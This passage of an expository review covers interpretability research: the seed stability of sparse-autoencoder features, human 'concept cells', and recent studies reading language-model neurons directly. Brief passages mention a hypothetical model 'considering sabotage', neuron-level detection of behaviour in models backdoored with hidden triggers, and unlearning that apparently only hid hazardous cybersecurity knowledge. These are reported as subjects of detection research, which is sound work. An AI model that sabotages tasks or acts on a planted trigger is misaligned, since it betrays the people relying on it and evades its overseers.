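The researchers took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its features, looked for a similar direction in the other 95. They counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The share of runs with a match is the feature's reappearance rate:

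$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

A feature counted as stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The average rate was about 75%. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell in between.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose because it allows two directions to differ by up to 45.6°. In the two-neuron example, each rotated axis has a similarity of 0.707 with an original one, so the colour cell and its mixed replacement would count as a match. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it shows that two runs found something related, but not that they found the same feature or that one label would suit both. With stricter thresholds, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose.

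The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number, trained at several levels of sparsity | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

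The original design, which penalizes total feature strength, is therefore much more repeatable than the later one, which fixes the number of active features, but it reconstructs the activity less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main design were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones better than automatic explanation scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but features could still get high explanation scores. A feature that reappears across SAE training runs is therefore better evidence of something the model has learned than a feature with a convincing label.

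### What the unstable features contain

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Automatic explanations of the unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanation alone with 88% accuracy.

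To see how much stable and unstable features each contribute, the researchers removed random groups of them from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model.

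This is reassuring because it suggests that the features that change between runs are mostly minor. But it seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's result that most of the important features in one GPT-2 dictionary did not reappear in a second run. The two groups may have matched features or measured importance differently, which could be checked by applying both measures to the same SAEs. Both groups propose the same remedy, a penalty on total strength.

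An average over ordinary text may also understate the importance of rare features, which may be the ones that matter most in a safety audit. Removing a feature that is active only when a model is considering sabotage, for example, will hardly affect the average prediction. Its rarity would also make it harder to learn the same way from different seeds.

A feature can be unstable without being noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of activity space, even though their individual directions differed. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also approximated those from other runs well.

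They built an artificial example to show how this can happen. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found the same plane but different axes within it. This is the rotation problem again, limited to one part of the space. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, that a curved shape has many equally good tilings, is another version of it.

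In GPT-2, the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spanned about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The close match between their leading directions is more informative, but saying that the features lie somewhere in this region is still vague. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this kind of ambiguity can produce unstable features, but they don't claim that it accounts for all of them.

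### What survives a change of seed

A neuron exists whether or not anyone assigns it to a type. If Posani and colleagues are right that most cortical areas have no distinct types of neuron, the individual recordings remain valid and only the categories are doubtful. The existence of an SAE feature is less certain, because the analysis produces the unit itself. If only one run in 96 finds a feature, it is unclear what a researcher can still say about it.

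If subtracting a direction from a model's activity stops the model from writing in Arabic, that result still holds when another SAE doesn't find the same direction. Other methods, such as probes, also find directions that no one expects an SAE to rediscover. But researchers can no longer treat an unstable feature as one of the model's own units. It is one of many directions they might have tried, so they need to compare its effects with those of nearby and random directions before attributing anything to it in particular.

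Claims about how many features there are, or which ones are missing, are much harder to defend. "The model has three features for base64" describes a dictionary of a certain size rather than the model. "The model has no feature for deception" is weaker still, since another run or a larger dictionary might find one, or the information might be spread over a region that no single feature covers. Reading one dictionary as a list of everything a model represents repeats the mistake of treating whatever groups an algorithm returns as cell types.

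A claim about a whole region can hold even if the features found in it differ between runs. If two runs divide the same plane differently, researchers can remove the whole plane and see what the model can no longer do. They can also check whether a label fits the whole plane or only one run's division of it. A claim about the region is usually less specific than a feature's label, but another laboratory could confirm it.

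Posani and colleagues counted a cluster of neurons only if it didn't come mostly from a single recording session. AI researchers could apply the same rule by training a second SAE and reporting which features reappear. Given the reappearance rates from GPT-2, roughly two thirds of the features found again in one extra run would be stable by the 95% standard, and just under 40% of those not found again would be truly unstable. One extra run is therefore a rough filter, and several would be better when an important conclusion depends on a feature.

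Researchers can also start a dictionary from repeatable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But some of its features drifted towards less repeatable directions during training, which suggests that those directions also help to describe the model's activity.

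## Concept cells and language-model neurons: the case for reading single units

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on how it is trained, whereas a model's neurons exist before anyone analyses them. In 2026 several groups re-examined language-model neurons and found them easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In neuroscience, a strong case for reading single units came from cells in the human brain that seemed to respond to one particular person. A calculation published a year after those cells were reported showed how testing with a limited set of pictures had made them look more specific than they probably are.

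### Cells for one actress

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight people with epilepsy. To find the source of their seizures, doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures made at least one unit respond (a unit is a single cell, or a few that the electrode could not tell apart). They then showed the patient three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in those pictures.

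One hippocampal unit responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but hardly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. A face and a written name share no simple visual property, so these units seemed to respond to the person or place the patient thought the picture showed.

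Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. A response had to exceed the unit's baseline firing by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes. Quian Quiroga and colleagues then measured how well each unit's firing separated the pictures of one subject from all the rest, and did the same for 99 groups of randomly chosen pictures. For 51 units, the separation was better for the subject than for any of the random groups. Most of the striatal studies lacked a control like this, but the control tests only whether a unit groups the pictures it was shown, not what else might drive the unit.

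Journalists wrote about a "Jennifer Aniston cell", and some linked it to the old idea of a grandmother cell, a cell that responds to only one person or thing. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of that idea, quotes a report that Quian Quiroga did not believe he had found one. He and his colleagues had given three reasons for doubt in their paper. Eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. The recordings covered only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. The researchers had also needed only about half an hour to find pictures that drove these cells, which would have been very lucky if each cell responded to only one thing.

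### From 88 pictures to about a hundred concepts

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned the argument about luck into an estimate. They defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stimuli that it responds to, and started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

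$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

For a cell that responded to one picture out of 100, this curve peaks at 1%, but there is a 5% chance that a, the fraction of things the cell responds to, is above 4.6%. If a person can recognise 20,000 things, a cell that responds to 1% of them would respond to 200.

We can therefore conclude very little from one cell, so Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 units from 34 sessions, including the units that responded to nothing. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. Suppose each unit responded to only one of 20,000 things. The chance that 88 pictures would include that thing is 0.44%, so about six of the 1,425 units should have responded. They found about eight per session, or roughly 270 in all.

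Their best estimate of a was 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to somewhere between 50 and 150 of them, and a typical picture activates about 5 million of the region's billion or so neurons. The estimate depends on what counts as a response and on whether the silent units belong to the system at all:

| Threshold above baseline | Units included | Average a | Things per cell |
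|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | All | 0.54% | 54–162 |
| 5 standard deviations | Half of the unresponsive ones left out | 0.9% | 90–270 |
| 3 standard deviations | All | 1.2% | 120–360 |
| 3 standard deviations | Half of the unresponsive ones left out | 1.8% | 180–540 |

Other biases work in the opposite direction and raise the estimate. Electrodes miss most of the cells around them because those cells stay silent, and the patients saw celebrities, landmarks and relatives, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar things. For these reasons Waydo and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound.

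Their model also assumes that all cells share the same sparseness, which fits the data less well. With a at 0.54%, an average session should have 15.9 responsive units, which together respond to 17.9 pictures. The real sessions averaged 7.9 responsive units, which together responded to 16.4 pictures. Half as many units responded to nearly as many pictures, which suggests that some cells respond to nothing in the experiment while others respond to several things.

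The cells might also track what is recent or familiar instead of storing everything a person knows. Each cell could then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time. With 42 units and 88 pictures, we would expect about eight responsive units per session if each cell responded to one thing and the system were tracking about 470 things (42 × 88 / 7.9).

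The calculation can't show whether the other things that activate a "Jennifer Aniston cell" are related to her. If they are, the name is too narrow but still a useful guide. If they are arbitrary, the cell resembles the polysemantic neurons that led AI researchers to SAEs. This is much easier to find out in a language model, where researchers can test a neuron on billions of tokens instead of 88 pictures.

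### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether researchers need SAE features to find a circuit, a small set of units that together produce one behaviour. They used subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the difference between its scores for the right and the wrong verb. The researchers replaced every unit outside a candidate circuit with its average over a set of sentences, and calculated

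$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where m_none is the difference with every unit at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the averaged one by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also replaced the circuit itself and checked that the preference disappeared. That second test matters because another part of the model might be able to do the same job, as other brain areas seem to have done when researchers silenced a monkey's lateral intraparietal area.

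Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests and were about as small as the best circuits of SAE features. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, though when measuring circuit size, Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token at which it matters.

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. The layer first computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies each one by a fixed list of 4,096 numbers and adds the results to produce the output. A single neuron affects nearly all of the output's entries, so a computation that involves few neurons can seem to involve thousands of units. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

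The rest of the gap came from how researchers rank units before choosing a circuit. A common score multiplies the change in a unit's activity between two sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural, by the estimated effect of that unit on m:

$$\text{score} = \Delta a \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The usual estimate of the effect averages over several intermediate values of *a* and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead computed the effect once, on a simplified version of the model with the nonlinear steps frozen, and then tested the chosen circuits in the original model. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features under the older ranking, but not under the newer one.

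The comparison looks fair to SAEs, since an SAE circuit could include whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct as an extra unit. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow test. The paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, so a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has the same activity in both and is left out of the circuit. The 200 neurons carry the difference between the sentences, but a small circuit does not guarantee that anyone can say what each neuron does. The researchers also found small sets of neurons for separate steps in a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. One set mapped the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

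### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped publish. That evidence came mainly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret hardly any of the neurons in its last layer.

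In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons that later layers could recover it from. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the network represented the car in those neurons but did not use it there. He also says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no one who has published one.

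His more persuasive evidence comes from a retrained network. He gave InceptionV1 newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, because the number of neurons hadn't changed. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

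This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 units in its last layer, or about one per class. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model needs to represent, but it would surely be much longer.

For a language model, Cammarata relies on audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which he calls preliminary. To follow his numbers, one has to know how neurons in most recent models work. Each computes two weighted sums of its input h, called the gate g and the up value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a curve:

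$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\;u .$$

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2 it is about −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u. So a neuron can have a large positive or a large negative activation, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. The brain may have a counterpart. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that have both a preferred feature and an anti-preferred one, and use both to cover their full range of firing.

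Cammarata reports that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have closely related minor roles. About 7% combine two connected jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. In an automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by even the most generous measure. However, the new count is by pole, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would pass as two clean units, even though it would be polysemantic by the older definition.

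He also acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as a single thing and on how many of the weak activations are included. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Waydo and colleagues found the same effect when they lowered their threshold from five standard deviations to three, which more than doubled their estimate.

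Cammarata argues that most of what looks like arbitrary mixing comes from a neuron branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it combined two unrelated things. But a few intermediate steps can connect almost any two ideas, so the explanation needs a test it could fail. Training records provide one, because the steps should appear in the right order. Cammarata followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret in the original InceptionV1 through training, and reports that they expanded to detect related things.

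Even if all this is right, superposition would remain elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. If most of the neurons mean different things, the residual stream must be in superposition, because it has to carry more things than it has dimensions. Clean neurons would therefore weaken the case for training an SAE on MLP activations more than the case for training one on the residual stream.

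### Strong activations, modes and predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept only the 320 strongest of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

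They describe this effect as modest, and its small size is impressive in one respect, because they removed activations in every layer at once. The SAE that reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute replaced the activity of only one layer. But a small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. On the invented loss curve that illustrated this for SAEs, a 2.9% rise, from 2.0 to 2.058, would match a model trained with about a third of the compute. And 320 active neurons per layer is still a lot to interpret when explaining one token, whereas typical SAEs use 64 or 128 features.

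For each text that activates a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. This let them study what the neuron does, rather than whether the texts are about one topic. They then grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. In most neurons they found either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

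AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Three tests used only those descriptions:

- **Detection.** A language model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron restored 73% of what could be restored of the damage from removing it.
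- **Synthesis.** A language model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the weakest, because random text is easy to tell apart from almost any topic. A neuron for Colorado would also pass with the description "American states", which is the same problem as in Gurnee and colleagues' politician-neuron example. The test would be more informative if it used passages about Utah instead of random text.

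Simulation is a much harder test to pass. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible simulation could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean that the description undid about 5.8. This is close to the test that Bricken and colleagues considered too expensive in 2023, in which labels have to predict activity well enough to replace it. But Tigges and colleagues tested strong activations, and the score covers only the damage from removing a single neuron. Replacing thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once would show how fast the errors add up.

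### What a neuron writes

A neuron's output has a simpler structure than its input, because the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever activates it, and only the amount and sign change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used this to reconsider what makes a neuron polysemantic. Both researchers were at Anthropic, Shone through its fellows programme.

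One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These meanings seem unrelated if you look only at the neuron's inputs, and the automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

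Identifying a language-model neuron by the word it promotes has the same strength and limitation as Fetz's method of identifying cortical cells by the muscles they drove. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" explains why an odd pair of inputs belongs together, but it does not predict which inputs will activate the neuron. Contributing one concept at a time is also a weaker requirement than having a single meaning. A neuron that promotes "John" for a disciple in one text and for a friend in another meets the weaker requirement, but a later layer must still distinguish between the two Johns.

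Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which helps in following a computation through the model. But they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore make most of them look irrelevant, as it would with two units that can each produce the output alone.

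In the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by reading both what activates each neuron and what it writes, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also did worse than trained probes when labelled examples were available. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. SAE features had done badly in AxBench, but that test used labels drawn from activating text, and results from different benchmarks are not a sound basis for ranking the two kinds of unit.

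Neurons have a clearer advantage when researchers want to know how further training has changed a model. A neuron keeps its place in the network, so Shone and Dunlap could directly compare each one before and after the training. With SAEs, a researcher would first have to decide whether a dictionary trained on the old model still fits the new one. Shone and Dunlap studied models that others had trained to misbehave in known ways, for example in response to a hidden trigger, and found neurons behind the trained behaviour. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

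### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. Later in November, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They again allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9% and counted the neurons each model needed to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs.

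| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose sharply, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Some of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number needed in each layer also rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

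The result shows that a complete account of what happens on one token gets longer as models grow. It doesn't show that the neurons in large models are hard to understand. A model that has learned more may use more neurons on each token, and each neuron could still have a single function. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

They also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire chose, kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, if one counts the neurons in its shared expert. The shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it alone. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

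The group also tested how the router affects selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in an expert look very selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only if researchers measure them on the tokens the router sends to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. For example, an expert that receives only legal text can easily seem to have neurons for particular legal terms. The group has not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be smaller there.

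### The old errors with neurons as the unit

Testingthewaters' question about which texts Goodfire used is the same one Waydo and colleagues asked about pictures. Ten billion tokens are a far better sample than 88 pictures, and the synthesis test adds new text from outside the collection. But that test still doesn't separate variables that occur together. If a neuron responds to indentation and its label is "code", a language model that writes code to activate it will indent the code, and the wrong label will pass the test. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished architectures.

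Focusing on strong activations causes more trouble for some variables than for others. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. For identity, little may be lost by looking only at these extremes. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, notes that researchers could decode from these cells which person a patient was seeing, but generally not which picture of that person. Even so, a hippocampal cell that responded to Stonehenge fired only 45% of its spikes in response to that picture. Weaker responses matter more for a continuous variable. An angle between two neurons' peaks is reflected in how strongly each neuron responds, so keeping only the strongest responses would make the estimate of the angle coarser.

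An average loss could easily miss such rounding. Suppose 2% of tokens depend on a continuous variable, such as the number of characters in a line, and the loss on those tokens rises by 1. The average rises by 0.02, or 1% of a loss of 2.0, well within the 2.9% budget. Single neurons have the same problem with curves as SAE features, because if each neuron covers part of a curve, someone still has to recognise the whole curve. Goodfire's sparsity result also doesn't rule out that curves matter. Researchers could test whether they do by removing the weak activations and checking tasks such as line breaking separately.

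Neurons can show where a model combines two variables, which gives them one advantage over SAE features in handling mixed responses. Exclusive-or needs a cell whose response is the product of two variables, and a gated neuron computes a product directly. If its gate receives a and its up value receives b, both either 0 or 1, its activation is 0.73 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. An SAE might include the combination as one more feature without showing where the model computed it. Tracing a neuron's inputs, as Tigges and colleagues do, can show that the neuron computed it. The modes they identify also include rarer responses that a single label would leave out. However, their method can count a group of related responses as one mode or several, so the share of neurons with a single mode depends partly on how it draws the boundaries.

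Null models are needed just as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs, because the analysts had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that many kinds of interpretability method, including causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of random networks. An agent that tries many descriptions of a neuron and keeps the best is also running many tests, so it should have to test the final description on new text.

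Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. These are a suitable control because a random direction in activity space mixes many neurons. If the method found as few modes in such directions as in neurons, the low count would come from the method. A randomly initialised model would instead test whether the descriptions reflect anything the model learned. That control would not work for Arora and colleagues' circuits, because their faithfulness score divides by the model's preference for the right verb, which is roughly zero in a random model.

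The evidence on causal role is the strongest part of the neuron work. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the output and checked both halves of the circuit, and Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off. Ablating the weakest activations disrupts the model less than zeroing a strongly active unit, because most of the weak values were already close to zero. Facts are spread across many neurons, which still limits what anyone can conclude about a single one.

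Neurons are a less arbitrary choice of axes than SAE features, which can change with the SAE's random seed. The model applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, and the 100-fold difference between circuits of activations and circuits of output entries suggests that this matters in practice. Neurons are still not the best axes for every purpose. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder to understand than explanations based on principal components.

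Principal components have an advantage on any measure of completeness that rewards variance, because they are chosen to capture as much variance as possible. That would not explain why people found them easier to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, before the architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making deep layers interpretable, so if he is right, neurons should do better in a newer network. Repeating the comparison on his retrained InceptionV1, with judges who don't know which units are neurons, would test this.
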